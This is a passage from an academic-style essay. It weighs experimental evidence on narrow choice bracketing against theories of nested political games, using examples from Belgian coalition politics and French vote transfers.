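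In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment in 2009 with real money. They found that 28% of participants chose a pair that was certain to be worse than another, and the share was higher in a survey about large hypothetical sums. They estimated that 89% of people bracket narrowly, meaning they treat each choice separately. The first figure is lower because people who do this may still choose a reasonable pair by luck.

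People who don't bracket broadly might bracket narrowly or do something in between, so Andrew Ellis and David Freeman designed tests for each possibility in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2024). Their subjects divided money between risky investments, divided it between other people, or shopped for goods whose cash value the experimenters had fixed. Depending on the task, 40% to 43% of subjects made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and at most 16% made choices consistent with broad bracketing. After allowing for how easily each theory could fit by chance, Ellis and Freeman classed 74% of subjects as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as something in between. The shopping task provides the strongest evidence because subjects only had to add up the value of two purchases, whereas unusual tastes might explain their choices in the other tasks.

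These experiments bear on some nested games more than others. An airline that sets fares on two routes makes two separate decisions, and it can easily set each fare without thinking of the other. When a party decides whether to withdraw a candidate, a single decision has consequences in several places, and activists who have just lost their candidate will draw the party's attention to the consequences for them. Narrow bracketing is therefore a bigger problem for theories of linked games than for Tsebelis's account of representatives who answer to their followers. It becomes a problem for that account too when the consequences elsewhere are distant, as when the Belgian leaders agreed on the Egmont Pact in secret and met their supporters months later.

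### Parties and governments

Parties and governments have advantages that students in a laboratory lack. They employ people to think about the next election, they may take weeks over a decision, and they have a strong incentive to avoid mistakes because they can lose office. Some political jobs also consist largely of considering several arenas together. Putnam's negotiator bargains both abroad and at home, and is expected to notice when a concession in one place causes trouble in the other. So students' failure to consider two purchases together, with a few dollars at stake, doesn't show that a chief whip will overlook voters.

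Still, expertise does not guarantee that people weigh their games together. In an experiment published in 2005, Michael Haigh and John List offered students and professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade a repeated bet that won two and a half times the stake with a probability of one third and otherwise lost the stake. A person who looks at one round at a time sees a loss in two rounds out of three, on average. Over three rounds with equal stakes, a single win is enough to finish ahead, so the chance of a loss is only about 30%. People who saw their results less often bet more, as one would expect if they judged each set of results separately. This effect was stronger among the traders than among the students.

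Staff can divide a problem as well as solve it. A foreign ministry handles the treaty, the party office handles the activists and the campaign team handles the marginal seats, and each may do its job very well. Unless somebody with authority over all three combines their advice, the organisation brackets narrowly, however clever its officials are. The faction fights that Lagerspetz found among the Finnish Socialists suggest a worse possibility, that nobody could weigh the games for the party as a whole.

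Researchers disagree about which players are likely to calculate. Munck points out that Tsebelis recommends game theory for elites, whereas the social theorist Jon Elster warns against using it for small numbers of actors. Elster's warning applies to most of the players in this literature. The best evidence for nested games is vote transfers in France, which depend on voters as well as parties. Either the parties steered their voters very effectively, or many ordinary people responded to the local balance themselves.

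Spillovers are also a rival explanation of the kind Green and Shapiro asked for. Bednar and colleagues suggest that communities with different experience may play the same game differently because they reason from different examples. Belgian leaders who had settled many disputes by taking turns might go on doing so out of habit. Tsebelis sets habit and culture aside at the start, but the two accounts imply different behavior when the payoffs in another arena change. Leaders who weigh all their games should adjust immediately, while leaders who follow a habit should take longer.

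France allows a test because the government redrew the constituencies in 1986. Some allies then faced closer races or stronger partners. If the local balance determines how well allies cooperate, vote transfers in 1988 should fit the balance in the new constituencies. If allies were following local custom, transfers should still resemble those of the old constituencies, at least for an election or two.
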